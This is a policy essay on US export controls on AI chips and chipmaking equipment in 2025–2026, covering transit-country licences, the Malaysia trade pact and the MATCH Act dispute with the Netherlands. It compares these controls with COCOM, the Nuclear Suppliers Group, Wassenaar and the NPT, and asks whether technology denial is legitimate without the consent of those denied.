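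The new destination licences apply to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil. BIS treats these five countries as transit countries, meaning likely routes for a denied user to obtain controlled goods or use them remotely. The commerce secretary can add other countries after consulting the secretary of state or the president's national security adviser. The new licences were the third change for the five countries in less than two years. The Diffusion Rule would have required licences for them, and the Trump administration had dropped that requirement.

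BIS also pressured governments directly. The Commerce Department will watch for countries that "tolerate evasion" of the rule, and may respond with import restrictions, new licence requirements or a lower status in the American export control system. It may also blacklist foreign companies that take part in evasion. A government that does nothing to stop evasion therefore risks penalties on trade unrelated to chips.

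The five governments had no formal opportunity to comment before the rule took effect. *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (Johnson, 2026) reports that the Commerce Department relied on the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, which lets it change export rules without prior notice and comment. BIS used the same power in January to relax the rules for China. A foreign government, like any company, can still comment on the November rule, but BIS does not need its approval.

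### What the transit countries said

Singapore's response was the most defensive, and it opposed evasion without endorsing the rule. The government called the country a "trusted international business hub" and said it did not condone companies using their association with Singapore to get around other countries' laws. It was asking American officials about the details and local companies about the effects, according to *Singapore defends status as a 'trusted business hub'* (Ang, 2026).

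Thailand came closer to agreeing. Kirida Bhaopichitr, its vice-minister for commerce, said the government was prepared for the rule and would examine companies more closely, especially data centres. She said it did not want Thailand to become a hub for sending American goods on to China. Indonesia said only that it was reviewing the rule and asking industry how it would affect operations and investment.

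Malaysia began requiring permits for exports of American AI chips in July 2025. On 13 November 2026, shortly before the new rule, its trade ministry said it was checking with customs whether imported chips had left the country and whether any such exports were lawful.

These governments have their own reasons to oppose smuggling. False customs declarations break local laws, and a country known for diversion could lose its data-centre investment. But they can oppose smuggling without agreeing that a local company may not rent computing power to a Chinese customer. BIS had long treated such rentals as outside its rules, and nothing in the four governments' statements suggests that they had asked for the change.

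### Inspections on foreign soil

American officials need the host government's consent to inspect a buyer abroad, because international law bars a state from enforcing its laws on another's territory without permission. These inspections, called end-use checks, are therefore the part of the system in which a foreign government's agreement matters most.

In the Megaspeed investigation, for example, Commerce Department agents visited the company's premises with Singaporean law enforcement in June 2025 and interviewed Alice Huang, who used to lead the company. Singapore has also investigated "potential false declarations" about servers that went through its territory to Malaysia. In Indonesia, officials raided the offices of a Megaspeed subsidiary as part of an inquiry the FBI had requested. Ang reports that they found unused server racks with the processors missing, which suggests nobody had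 installed the chips there.

Singapore and Indonesia could have refused to help, so their consent was more than a formality. But when a government refuses, the immediate penalty falls on the company that was due to be checked. Under a policy that BIS adopted in October 2022, if a host government prevents a check for 60 days, BIS begins adding the company to a list of unverified buyers. After another 60 days, BIS can move the company to the Entity List, which subjects it to much stricter licensing.

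Host governments also consent to each of these checks separately, whereas non-nuclear members of the NPT accept IAEA inspectors under a standing agreement. The American agents in Singapore were checking compliance with US rules and reported to the US government.

### Chip deals with the Gulf

Some governments have negotiated terms before receiving chips. In May 2025, during President Trump's visit to the Gulf, the United States and the United Arab Emirates announced a partnership on AI. According to the White House, the Emirates committed to bring their national security regulations closer to American ones, including protections against the diversion of American technology. They also promised to invest in data centres in the United States at least as large and powerful as those in the Emirates.

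In November 2025 the Commerce Department authorised sales of advanced Nvidia chips to the Emirati company G42 and the Saudi company Humain. Each could buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 GB300 processors if it met security and reporting requirements.

Like the NPT, these deals gave recipients technology in return for accepting restrictions. But the Gulf governments agreed to guard the capability in question so that they could have more of it, rather than give it up. China, which took no part in the negotiations, is denied that capability as a result.

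### Malaysia's promise to align

Malaysia has consented most explicitly to American export controls, in a trade agreement that President Trump and Malaysia's prime minister, Anwar Ibrahim, signed in Kuala Lumpur on 26 October 2025. Article 5.2 of the *Agreement Between the United States of America and Malaysia on Reciprocal Trade* (American Presidency Project, 2025) commits Malaysia to "align with all unilateral export controls in force by the United States". Malaysia must also ensure that its companies do not "backfill" these controls by selling what American companies may not. It also agrees to cooperate in restricting its nationals' dealings with companies on the Entity List and American sanctions lists.

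This is a broader commitment than any of the supplier clubs requires. Members of the Wassenaar Arrangement help write the control list and decide each sale for themselves, whereas Malaysia would be accepting rules that another government had written alone. In return, the United States "may" consider Malaysia's cooperation when it administers its export controls, so Malaysia gains no right to buy chips.

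The text leaves open whether the promise covers American controls adopted after it was signed, such as the November 2026 rule. The words "in force" could mean in force when the two leaders signed, or at any time. Another article, on border measures, expressly mentions those that the United States "may adopt in the future". Malaysia could argue that the drafters therefore named future measures when they wanted to include them.

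Malaysia made these promises under pressure from tariffs. Washington had set the rate on Malaysian goods at 24%, raised it to 25% and then lowered it to 19%. Griffith University's *Malaysia and the United States* says Malaysia gave up a lot for this relief and notes that even Tengku Zafrul, the trade minister at the time, acknowledged the arrangement was lopsided. Malaysia also agreed to facilitate about $70 billion of investment in the United States over ten years. *Malaysia's Trump Tariff Deal Part II* (Yin, 2025) calls this an unusual reversal of capital flows and warns that the agreement could limit Malaysia's ability to set its own industrial policy.

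Malaysia still faced the threat of tariffs after signing. If it makes a new trade agreement with a country that "jeopardizes essential U.S. interests", and consultations fail, the United States can terminate its own agreement with Malaysia and reimpose the original tariff. RANE's *Kuala Lumpur Declares Trade Deal Null and Void* (2026) reports that critics in Malaysia called this a "poison pill". The agreement also does not stop the United States from imposing additional tariffs on national security grounds, even if Malaysia complies with everything.

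The domestic argument focused on Article 5.1, which requires Malaysia to match certain American import restrictions on other countries. Azmin Ali, a former trade minister now in opposition, called it the "most damaging clause" and said it would force Malaysia to side with Washington. Zafrul replied that Malaysia would act only if necessary, under its own laws and on concerns that both countries shared, as The Nation's *Malaysia defends US trade pact dubbed 'act of surrender' amid sovereignty concerns* reports. The wording of Article 5.1 partly supports him, since it refers to "a shared economic or national security concern". His defence is weaker for export controls, because Article 5.2 puts no such condition on the duty to align and specifies only that Malaysia will act "through its domestic regulatory process".

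The agreement was to take effect 60 days after the two governments notified each other that they had completed their legal procedures, or on another date they agreed on. Malaysia had not ratified it by 20 February 2026, when the US Supreme Court ruled that the emergency powers law used to impose the tariffs did not authorise them. In March, Zafrul's successor, Johari Abdul Ghani, said the ruling had made the agreement null and void, according to Free Malaysia Today's *Johari confirms Malaysia-US trade deal nullified* (2026).

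His statement did not formally end the agreement. Either side can terminate it with 180 days' written notice, and RANE reported that month that neither had given notice. By July Johari was again describing ratification as undecided, and he promised to consult members of parliament before any decision, according to The Star's *MPs to be engaged before US trade pact ratification, says Johari* (2026). The agreement therefore seems to be signed but not in force, which would mean Malaysia has no treaty obligation to align with American chip rules.

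Malaysia still wants the benefits of having signed the agreement. It is one of 14 economies facing proposed American tariffs under a different law, the Trade Act of 1974, with headline rates of 15% to 35% (Free Malaysia Today, *Malaysia to seek 19% US tariff ceiling in talks until March 2027*, 2026). Malaysiakini's *'You promised us 19pct'* (2026) reports Johari arguing that Malaysia should keep the advantage of being among the first to sign. On 1 December he said Malaysia's rate could reach 28%, and his government wants Washington to consider Malaysia's commitments under the agreement when setting it (Free Malaysia Today, *US tariff on Malaysian goods could reach 28%, says Johari*, 2026). Those commitments include the promise on export controls, so Malaysia may yet ratify the agreement to avoid a higher tariff.

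## Do AI chip controls resemble COCOM, today's clubs or the NPT?

AI chip controls resemble COCOM more than they resemble today's clubs or the NPT. COCOM's members wanted to keep a rival behind in technology, and the United States now wants to do the same to China. Neither rival consented to the restrictions. The main difference is that COCOM's members agreed on their list together, while the United States writes most chip rules alone and presses other suppliers to follow.

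### What the other suppliers hold

No country makes advanced AI chips alone. American companies lead in design. ASML, a Dutch company, is the only maker of extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machines, which print the finest circuits. It depends on the German suppliers Zeiss and Trumpf. Japanese companies make other essential chipmaking equipment. Taiwanese factories produce most of the advanced processors, and South Korean companies make much of the high-bandwidth memory that sits beside them. CSIS's *Understanding U.S. Allies' Current Legal Authority* quotes an American official who told Reuters, after the first controls of October 2022, that the controls would "lose effectiveness over time if other countries don't join us".

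The Netherlands and Japan announced their own controls in March 2023, reportedly under a deal with Washington. The Dutch government relied on Article 9 of the EU's dual-use regulation, which lets a member state control unlisted goods on public security or human rights grounds. The Dutch rules require a licence to export certain chipmaking equipment, including some of ASML's older deep ultraviolet machines. ASML has never shipped an extreme ultraviolet (EUV) machine to China, according to Stanciuc's *Netherlands calls US bid to curb ASML exports unacceptable* (2026). Japan used a 1949 foreign-trade law to require licences for 23 types of equipment.

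The Japanese controls took effect in July 2023 and the Dutch ones in September. Chinese companies stockpiled equipment in the meantime. A Financial Times analysis of customs data found that China imported $5 billion of chipmaking equipment in June and July 2023, up from $2.9 billion in the same months of 2022, and that most of it came from the Netherlands and Japan.

South Korea and Taiwan have relied more on laws outside their export-control systems. South Korea has repeatedly used an act on industrial technology to stop companies from transferring know-how to mainland China, but its purpose was to protect Korean competitiveness. Taiwan restricts its citizens and companies from helping China's chip industry. In June 2025 it also added Huawei and SMIC, two of China's most important chip companies, to its list of restricted buyers.

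In December 2024 the United States extended the foreign direct product rule to South Korean chipmaking equipment and high-bandwidth memory without waiting for South Korea to act. The rule applies even when the goods are shipped from South Korea. CSIS notes that South Korea might gain an exemption if it adopts equivalent controls.

### Powers the allies lack

All these governments can require licences for goods that the four supplier clubs have not listed, but their other powers are much narrower than the American government's. EU countries have no equivalent of the American Entity List and must use sanctions law to block sales to a particular company. Japan's list of restricted buyers covers only those involved in weapons of mass destruction or certain military uses. Controls on services, such as helping a customer run a factory, apply only when weapons of mass destruction are involved.

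Kevin Wolf, a former head of export administration at the Commerce Department, told the Senate in February 2023 that under the deal with the Netherlands and Japan, Dutch and Japanese engineers could still support advanced chipmaking in China, which American rules forbid American citizens to do. He said that companies from the two countries could also sell China goods and services that their American competitors could not, and that Japan planned to review license applications without the presumption of denial that American officials usually apply.

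No ally has a meaningful equivalent of the foreign direct product rule either. Without such a rule, companies can avoid their government's controls by producing abroad. In 2019 Japan began requiring individual licences for exports of three groups of chipmaking chemicals to South Korea, another American ally. According to a World Bank analysis cited by CSIS, Japanese companies moved production to their subsidiaries in South Korea, where the requirement did not apply.

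China has gone further than the allies by passing at least five laws since 2020 to strengthen its economic powers. It can now blacklist foreign companies and apply its export controls outside its territory.

Weak legal powers only partly explain why the allies have done less than Washington wants. The Netherlands and Japan acted in 2023 under laws they already had, so they could probably have acted sooner or restricted more equipment. They had reasons not to, including pressure from China, whose ambassador to the Netherlands, Tan Jian, had warned that his country "won't just swallow this".

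### The MATCH Act

In April 2026, members of Congress from both parties proposed a deadline for closing the gap. The *Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware (MATCH) Act* (2026), as introduced in the Senate, would give allied makers of chipmaking equipment 150 days to match American restrictions. If they did not, the Commerce Department would have to apply American controls to their goods.

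Suppose the bill became law in this form on 1 January 2027, and ASML wanted to sell a DUV immersion machine to a Chinese chipmaker. By 2 March the Commerce and State Departments would have to list the equipment that China and other "countries of concern" cannot make themselves. Equipment stays on the list unless one of those countries makes a version that can compete with the market leader's, in volumes that meet 75% of the countries' combined demand. The bill puts DUV immersion machines on the list from the start.

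American diplomats would meanwhile ask the Dutch government to block all sales and servicing of such machines in China, except at existing factories that foreign companies own and run. They would also ask it to cut off named Chinese companies, including Huawei and SMIC, from almost all equipment and parts with an American connection.

By 31 May the two departments would have to certify either that the Netherlands had complied or that diplomacy had failed and further delay would harm American security. They could extend the deadline once, to 29 August at the latest, if the Dutch were taking "concrete, verifiable steps". If they certified failure, the Commerce Department would have to claim jurisdiction over ASML's machine. The bill allows this for foreign goods with any American content and for goods containing chips made with American technology. CSIS concluded that similar wording in the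 December 2024 rule covers effectively every chip in the world, so a machine containing a chip would qualify.

If the Netherlands later adopted equivalent controls, the Commerce Department "may" lift its own. If the department then found that the Dutch had weakened theirs, it would have to reimpose the American controls within 60 days. Even if the Dutch government did everything Washington asked, it would have no right to have the American controls lifted.

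The sponsors mainly argue that the present arrangement is unfair to American companies, which have lost sales on a large scale to allied competitors that may still supply what American companies may not. Ricketts says it "puts American companies last" (Office of Senator Pete Ricketts, *Ricketts, Kim to Introduce MATCH Act*, 2026). Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations adds that chipmaking equipment is the Netherlands' largest export to China and Japan's second largest. The bill covers whole countries because the sponsors also want to stop Chinese companies from using front companies to get round bans on particular buyers.

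They present the deadline as leverage for diplomacy, and they call a diplomatic agreement "the best and most sustainable path to alignment" in the bill's opening section. But a government that negotiates under this deadline knows that its companies will face American controls if it refuses. It can choose only who administers the restrictions, and perhaps bargain over incentives.

### The European objection

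The Dutch government objects to the coercion as well as to the restrictions. In June its trade minister, Sjoerd Sjoerdsma, argued in Washington that export control works best when countries "cooperate out of conviction", according to NL Times' *Dutch government irritated by U.S. plans for new ASML export restrictions* (2026). In November he told parliament that the Netherlands "will not be dictated to", as Quell reports in *Trade minister hits out at US bill to curb ASML sales* (2026). The foreign ministry called extraterritorial measures "unacceptable between partners".

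A lot of money is also at stake. ASML earned €27 billion in China over three years, between 26% and 36% of its revenue, and expects about 20% of its sales to come from there in 2026. Its finance chief, Roger Dassen, argues that limits on sales would only make Chinese competitors develop their own machines faster. He has an obvious interest in saying so, but COCOM's critics made similar arguments about other suppliers.

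On 30 November Germany, France, Belgium, Portugal and Sweden backed the Dutch at a meeting of EU trade ministers. Afterwards the EU's trade commissioner, Maroš Šefčovič, said controls between allies "must be agreed, not imposed". He offered closer coordination "on an equal footing" and said European controls had no leakage, according to *European allies oppose U.S. chip export control bill* (2026), a report by China's state news agency, Xinhua, that draws on POLITICO.

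Šefčovič's point about leakage does not answer the sponsors' main complaint, which is about sales that European law allows and that even perfect enforcement would not stop. In June, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick reportedly alleged leakage as well, saying that one of ASML's most sophisticated machines had reached China. ASML denied this.

The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved an amended version of the bill on 22 April by 36 votes to 8, according to the *MATCH Act* page on wtfvote.us, a site that tracks legislation. Chow's *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains* (2026) reports that by July members of Congress were trying to add it and two other China measures to the annual defence bill, and that Beijing called the restrictions a threat to global supply chains. The MATCH Act still looked unlikely to pass until the Megaspeed scandal broke in November, according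 to Reiners's *New US Chip Controls Squeeze Europe* (2026).

The bill's prospects are now much better. The news agency ANP, in Dagblad010's *Jetten haalt bij Macron uit naar VS-plan exportbeperking ASML* (2026), expects a vote in mid-December and sees almost no chance of defeat while the bill remains tied to defence spending. The Dutch parliament has written to American lawmakers, and on 4 December Prime Minister Rob Jetten announced a direct appeal to Congress, as reported in The Hague Insider's *Dutch Prime Minister Jetten takes fight over MATCH Act and ASML* (2026). If the bill passes, Reiners expects the White House to have discretion over how strictly to apply it. The Senate version would allow this, because it imposes American controls on allied goods only after two departments in the President's administration certify that diplomacy has failed.

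### Pax Silica

Washington has also tried a friendlier way of organising suppliers. On 12 December 2025 the State Department held the first summit of Pax Silica, an initiative to secure the supply chain for AI and semiconductors. Digital Policy Alert's *Pax Silica Declaration* lists nine countries behind the announcement: the United States, Japan, South Korea, Singapore, the Netherlands, Britain, Israel, the United Arab Emirates and Australia. Ten more countries signed the declaration at a second summit on 25 June 2026. The Netherlands seems to have signed only then, the same month Sjoerdsma was in Washington to lobby against the MATCH Act.

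Pax Silica includes many of the countries a chip club would need, but it does not appear to work like one. It seems to be a political declaration about securing supply, with no common control list and no rule for deciding what members may sell. There is also no sign that members must tell one another when they refuse a sale, as Nuclear Suppliers Group members must.

Singapore's experience suggests that participation gives little protection from American controls. Singapore took part in the launch, yet in its rule of November 2026 the United States named it as a transit country and required licences for chips sent there. COCOM members also faced American re-export rules, but they had a vote on the common list, whereas Singapore has no comparable say over the American list.

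### The five arrangements compared

| | COCOM | Nuclear Suppliers Group | Wassenaar | NPT | AI chip controls |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Did the denied states agree? | No | Most did, through the NPT | No, unless they are members | Yes, some under pressure | No |
| What do they get in return? | Nothing, apart from exceptions | Nuclear trade under safeguards | Nothing specific | Civilian technology and a promise of disarmament talks | Nothing guaranteed; China may buy some chips |
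| Who checks compliance? | Member governments | IAEA and exporting governments | Exporting governments | IAEA | US officials, with host governments' permission; allies for their own exports |
| How do suppliers decide? | Unanimously | Consensus on rules; each decides its own sales | Consensus on lists; each decides its own sales | Treaty text, which is very hard to amend | The US alone on chips; each ally on its own equipment |
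| How can a state leave? | Members could stop complying; targets had no exit | Members can withdraw; buyers have no separate exit | Members can withdraw; outsiders have no exit | Three months' notice | The US can change its rules at will; China has no exit |

China's lack of consent is the clearest point in the comparison for chips. Other governments have agreed to parts of the system, but China is the country the controls are mainly meant to hold back.

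Washington may now approve capped sales of Nvidia's H200 chips to China. This is closer to a COCOM exception than to the NPT's promise of civilian technology, because the United States set the cap to suit itself and China made no commitment that would entitle it to the chips. Washington could therefore restore the presumption of denial without breaking a bargain with China.

Each supplier country also does its own checking. American officials check chip buyers, and Dutch authorities license exports of Dutch lithography machines. The controls have no international agency like the IAEA, which holds records under the NPT and reports to all the governments concerned.

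A single label is slightly misleading because chip controls and equipment controls are decided differently. BIS can rewrite the chip rules without other governments' consent, and did so twice in 2026. Equipment controls also depend on Dutch law, which BIS cannot change, although it can claim jurisdiction over Dutch goods that depend on American technology. The MATCH Act would require it to do so.

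An ally can legally relax its own controls at any time, but doing so has less effect if American rules then apply to the same goods. The United States can withdraw its controls much more easily, and it needed no partner's consent for its reversals in 2025 and 2026.

### How close is COCOM?

Of the three, COCOM is most like the chip controls because it had a similar purpose. Its defenders measured its success by how many years the United States was ahead of the Soviet Union, and American officials have described the chip controls in the same way. In December 2023 Gina Raimondo, then commerce secretary, said the United States was a couple of years ahead of China and declared, "No way are we going to let them catch up." COCOM also restricted dual-use goods with large civilian markets, as the chip controls do, and in both cases the United States has used its own technology to pressure allied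 exporters.

Even the MATCH Act has precedents. The Battle Act threatened to cut off aid to allies, and, in a closer parallel, President Reagan claimed authority over foreign companies during the 1982 pipeline dispute. The MATCH Act would give a president less discretion to do nothing than the Battle Act did, because the Commerce Department would have to act once the certificate of failure was issued.

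However, COCOM gave allied governments a place to argue for their own companies' sales and object to American ones. The Dutch government has no such forum for ASML, and no vote on how many H200s Nvidia may ship to China. This makes the MATCH Act harder to defend to the Dutch, since it would tighten the limits on their main technology company while American policy allows capped chip sales to China. The British made a similar complaint in 1982 about American wheat sales to the Soviet Union.

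The allies also agree less about the purpose of the controls than COCOM's members did. Reiners argues that European governments do not share the US interest in undermining China's AI industry, and that the EU even benefits from Chinese competition with American AI companies. European governments are becoming tougher on China, but mainly to defend their own industries. Their controls on chipmaking equipment suggest that they accept some security case for denial, but they have not accepted that China should stay behind in AI generally.

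### Would a new COCOM fix this?

One proposed remedy is a new COCOM, in which a small group of allied producer countries would agree on a common list of chips and equipment and openly aim it at China. Russia could not block additions to the list, as it can at Wassenaar, and the members would not be bound by Wassenaar's founding promise that it "will not be directed against any state or group of states".

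A new club would still face the gaps in allied law. If the members agreed to deny equipment to SMIC, for example, an EU country would have no export-control list to put the company on. The members would have to pass new legislation or use sanctions powers meant for other purposes. European governments would also have to accept an open embargo on China, a much larger trading partner than the Soviet Union ever was. Lind and Mastanduno consider the present task harder than COCOM's.

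The United States would also have to give something up. If a new COCOM kept the old unanimity rule, the Netherlands or Japan could object to American chip sales in China, and Washington could no longer change the common list in a day. Washington would find a club without that rule easier to accept, but America's partners would gain little from joining. The MATCH Act avoids this bargain. It could produce lists almost as uniform as COCOM's, but American officials would judge whether other countries' controls are good enough.

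### The resemblance to today's clubs

Controls on equipment resemble Wassenaar more than controls on chips do. The Dutch and Japanese governments each keep a control list and decide which sales to license, and neither applies a blanket ban to China. The EU's "500 series" and the American licence exception for countries with equivalent controls have brought several lists closer together outside Wassenaar. Together, these measures work much like a club without formal membership.

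But Wassenaar's members set their list jointly, whereas BIS alone decides which countries qualify for the American exception. The headquarters test also means the American chip rules restrict a country's companies, not just a sensitive product.

The Nuclear Suppliers Group is a weaker match, because chip buyers have not signed a treaty that suppliers can cite. The Dutch and American governments discuss ASML's exports, but neither has accepted a duty to consult the other like the one the group's members have.

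### A non-proliferation regime in all but name?

A more ambitious view is that the chip controls amount to a de facto non-proliferation regime. Its supporters can cite BIS's October 2022 announcement that Americans who help make advanced chips in China could be supporting weapons of mass destruction. BIS used rules written for such weapons to require licences for that help. American licensing also reaches well beyond China, and the Gulf deals loosely resemble the NPT's exchange of technology for safeguards.

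The AI Diffusion Rule came closest to the NPT, because its tiers of countries resembled the treaty's two classes of member. But the rule assigned countries to tiers without their governments' consent. Since Washington dropped it, the remaining controls have been aimed much more narrowly at China.

CSIS found that none of the allied governments it studied treats advanced chipmaking as related to weapons of mass destruction. If they did, they could use their existing powers to stop their citizens from helping Chinese chipmakers. Their disagreement with the United States weakens any claim that suppliers recognise a common non-proliferation rule.

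The controls also have a different aim from the NPT, which is meant to stop more states from acquiring nuclear weapons. China already makes AI chips, though it depends on foreign equipment, and CSIS judged its AI industry competitive with America's after the Chinese company DeepSeek released a leading model in early 2025. Washington is trying to limit the scale and quality of what China can build. It is also helping the Gulf states build large data centres, so more countries are gaining AI capability under American conditions. A nuclear equivalent would slow one state's existing weapons programme while supplying warheads to trusted buyers, which is almost the opposite of what the NPT's members agreed to.

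## Is technology denial legitimate without the consent of those denied?

China never agreed to the chip controls, but that alone does not make them illegitimate. Governments can have good reason to keep a dangerous technology from a state that wants it. The more serious objections are that the United States applies its controls to sales by other countries' companies without those countries' agreement, and that it has sometimes relaxed them for reasons that have little to do with security.

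Buchanan and Keohane (2006), in *The Legitimacy of Global Governance Institutions*, distinguish two meanings of legitimacy. An institution is legitimate in the normative sense if it has the right to make rules and penalize those who break them, and in the sociological sense if people widely believe it has that right. Votes and official statements are direct evidence only of belief. Obedience is weak evidence even of belief, since a government may follow a rule for profit or for fear of the penalty. Thailand, for example, promised to examine its data centres more closely just after Washington had threatened countries that tolerate evasion.

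### Why state consent does not settle the question

Buchanan and Keohane reject the traditional view that an international institution is legitimate if states created it by consent and followed international law in doing so. They argue that state consent is not sufficient because many governments are undemocratic and violate their citizens' rights. A government with no right to speak for its people cannot make an institution legitimate by signing a treaty.

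Buchanan and Keohane also doubt that state consent is necessary for legitimacy, because requiring every state's consent would give tyrannies a veto. One objection is that the requirement protects weak states from strong ones. They answer that weak states are the majority in multilateral institutions and generally have more to fear from what powerful states do outside those institutions. This answer is less convincing for supplier clubs, which most weak states have not joined.

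Consent from democracies counts for more, but it is not sufficient either. Staying out of an institution such as the WTO may hurt a weak democracy so much that its consent is hardly voluntary. Democratic governments also answer to their own citizens, not to the foreigners their decisions affect. Buchanan and Keohane would therefore presume an institution illegitimate unless democracies that respect their citizens' rights continue to consent to it.

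An authoritarian government in South Korea ratified the NPT in 1975 under Canadian pressure, which by this standard did little for the treaty's legitimacy. The support of later, elected governments counts for much more.

### What an institution needs instead

Buchanan and Keohane propose three main criteria for legitimacy. An institution must not persist in serious injustices, above all violations of basic human rights. It must provide benefits people could not otherwise get, and its claim to legitimacy weakens if a feasible alternative would do significantly better and would not be too hard to switch to. Its conduct must also roughly match its own procedures and goals, which they call integrity. An institution that fails one of these criteria may still be legitimate if the alternatives are bad enough.

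Outsiders often cannot tell whether an institution meets these criteria. Buchanan and Keohane therefore want institutions to justify controversial decisions in public and to release enough information for outsiders to challenge them. They also want outsiders to be able to dispute whom the institution answers to. They point out that the World Bank has traditionally been highly accountable to its biggest donors.

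Lefkowitz (2016), in *Democracy, Legitimacy, and Global Governance*, similarly argues that international institutions can gain some legitimacy from what they achieve, even if nobody agreed to them under free and fair conditions. *The politics of legitimacy* (2010) criticises the assumption behind Buchanan and Keohane's approach, that international institutions exist to serve common welfare. This criticism matters for technology denial because COCOM's members never meant it to benefit the Soviet Union, and an arrangement is hard to judge by its benefits when one side's gain is the other's loss.

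### How the Nuclear Suppliers Group measures up

The NSG fits Buchanan and Keohane's approach better than COCOM does, because almost every country gains if fewer states have nuclear weapons. It also doesn't obviously violate human rights. Its critics argue that it holds back development. Writing from Islamabad, Batool argues in *Rebuilding nuclear credibility through fair energy access* that excluding countries outside the NPT from civilian nuclear trade limits efforts to cut emissions, and that these countries are often among the most vulnerable to climate change.

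Buchanan and Keohane warn against "duty dumping", or assuming that an institution has a duty because it can help and nobody else is helping. Being able to sell Pakistan more reactors does not mean that the suppliers owe it any. NPT members have a better claim than Pakistan, because Article IV promises them cooperation.

The main alternative to the Nuclear Suppliers Group (NSG) is a global treaty on nuclear trade. In *Strengthening Legitimacy and Political Will for Nuclear Trade Controls*, Hibbs (2013) warns that existing controls could lose legitimacy during negotiations for such a treaty, and he doubts that all governments would agree on its terms. The NSG therefore probably passes the test of comparative benefit for now.

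The Nuclear Suppliers Group (NSG) does worst on integrity. Buchanan and Keohane's example of poor integrity is the International Monetary Fund in the 1990s, which relaxed its lending standards for countries with rich and powerful patrons. The NSG's exemption for India, which Washington pushed through in 2008, looks much the same. The group publishes its guidelines and lists, but its members make decisions in private, and a refused buyer has no forum in which to demand reasons. The NSG therefore has a fair claim to make rules for its own members but a weaker claim to set terms for everyone else.

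### The charge that suppliers run a cartel

Developing countries have objected to the NSG from the start. *Joyner on the NSG* (2011) reports that the Non-Aligned Movement considers the group "an illegitimate supplier state cartel" with no mandate from the NPT. The Movement argues that the suppliers unilaterally changed the treaty's bargain by adding conditions to civilian nuclear trade. Because most NPT members belong to the Movement, this belief seriously damages the group's sociological legitimacy. Hibbs adds that many of these countries will not accept further trade controls until the nuclear powers share their technology and disarm.

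Joyner, a law professor, thinks the complaint is also legally sound. The standard rules of treaty interpretation require lawyers to read each clause in light of the treaty's purpose, and he thinks the NPT has three purposes of equal weight: preventing the spread of weapons, disarmament and peaceful use. He argues that between 1998 and 2008 officials of the nuclear powers, especially Americans, treated the first as the main one and the right to peaceful use as an unfortunate loophole. They then tried to make exports conditional on terms such as an Additional Protocol, or the buyer's agreement to get nuclear material only from a multilateral source. Joyner concludes that such conditions unlawfully restrict the right in Article IV and arguably breach the suppliers' duty to facilitate exchange.

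He wrote just after the NSG tightened its rules on enrichment and reprocessing in 2011. A buyer of this technology must belong to the NPT, comply fully with its safeguards agreement, report to the Security Council committee on Resolution 1540 and sign an end-use agreement with the supplier. With one exception, it also needs an Additional Protocol, which the group did not make a condition of nuclear trade in general. Suppliers follow a general "policy of restraint" even when a buyer meets every condition.

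Jeffrey Lewis, an arms control scholar, published Joyner's article on his website but wrote that he "couldn't disagree more". He instead questioned whether the new rules were strict enough.

One weakness in Joyner's legal argument is that Article IV protects a state's right to use nuclear energy, not a right to buy a particular plant from a particular seller. For a refusal to be unlawful, the duty to facilitate exchange would have to override the supplier's own judgement of the risk. Joyner himself says only that the conditions "arguably" breach that duty. One of the conditions he attacks, compliance with a full safeguards agreement, also adds little to what Article III already requires.

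The charge is stronger as a complaint about fairness. Joyner says the NSG began as a group for clarifying the NPT's export clause, but Hibbs writes that its mission was never based on the treaty. If Hibbs is right, suppliers cannot claim that buyers consented to the group's extra conditions by signing the NPT. Suppliers also remain bound by Article IV of the NPT when they act through a club.

### China's resolution on peaceful uses

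China belongs to the NSG, but it took up the recipients' complaint at the UN by sponsoring the General Assembly resolution *Promoting international cooperation on peaceful uses in the context of international security* (2021). The resolution recalls the treaties on nuclear, biological and chemical weapons and accepts that states should not misuse peaceful cooperation to acquire such weapons. The Assembly also notes "with concern" that "undue restrictions" on exports to developing countries persist, and it wants control arrangements to be transparent and open to all states.

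The resolution's most ambitious passage recognises an "inalienable right of all States" to take part in the fullest possible exchange of equipment, materials and information for peaceful purposes. The wording closely follows Article IV of the NPT, but that article covers only nuclear energy and belongs to a treaty whose non-nuclear members renounced nuclear weapons. The resolution extends the right to other technologies and to states that have promised nothing in return. The only limit it sets is that the exchange must accord with "relevant international obligations".

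The Assembly's practical requests are milder. It urges members not to keep restrictions that conflict with obligations they have accepted, without naming any, and asks the Secretary-General to report on members' views.

The UN General Assembly adopted the resolution on 24 December 2021 by 78 votes to 53, with 32 abstentions. More governments opposed it or abstained than supported it. The Assembly adopted a follow-up with the same title on 7 December 2022. The 2021 text does not mention AI chips, and Assembly resolutions of this kind do not bind states. The 2021 vote is evidence that governments are deeply divided over supplier controls, but not that most of them reject the clubs.

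### The right not to sell

Defenders of supplier clubs can reply that a club needs no right to govern buyers, because it does not govern them. Any state may decline to sell, and its refusal places no duty on the buyer, who is free to make the item or look for it elsewhere. On this view the NSG governs only its members, all of whom have consented.

This argument omits that the seller is usually a company, not the state. The company wants to make the sale and its government forbids it, so the right in question is the government's authority over its own exporters. Governments have limited that authority by treaty. WTO members have agreed to a general rule against restricting exports, and a member that restricts them for security reasons has to rely on an exception.

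The argument also weakens when suppliers act together. A buyer refused by one of ten suppliers can go to the other nine, but if all ten agree to refuse, the buyer may be unable to get the item, and the agreement affects it much as a rule would. The cartel charge is therefore most convincing where a club controls nearly all production and buyers cannot make the item themselves.

Supplier clubs can also appeal to the harm they prevent. If a state builds a nuclear weapon, its neighbours bear much of the danger, and their safety should not depend on that state's consent. This is probably the best justification for denying nuclear technology to states that never joined the NPT. But the argument holds only if the harm is serious and the item contributes to it, and the suppliers judge both themselves. It supports refusing centrifuge parts more clearly than refusing ordinary machine tools, and it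 does not justify refusals meant to protect the suppliers' own sales.

Unlike the MTCR and Wassenaar, the NSG can also be defended on the ground that it helps carry out the NPT, which most buyers have signed. This defence works for NPT members, subject to Joyner's objection.

### Chips and other countries' sales

The right not to sell covers a shipment of Nvidia chips from the United States to Shanghai. It does not obviously cover a chip that a Taiwanese factory makes for a Malaysian data centre, or a Dutch machine bound for China. In these cases the United States penalises sales between foreign companies. This is ruling in Buchanan and Keohane's sense, so Washington must justify it by a right to rule rather than a right not to sell.

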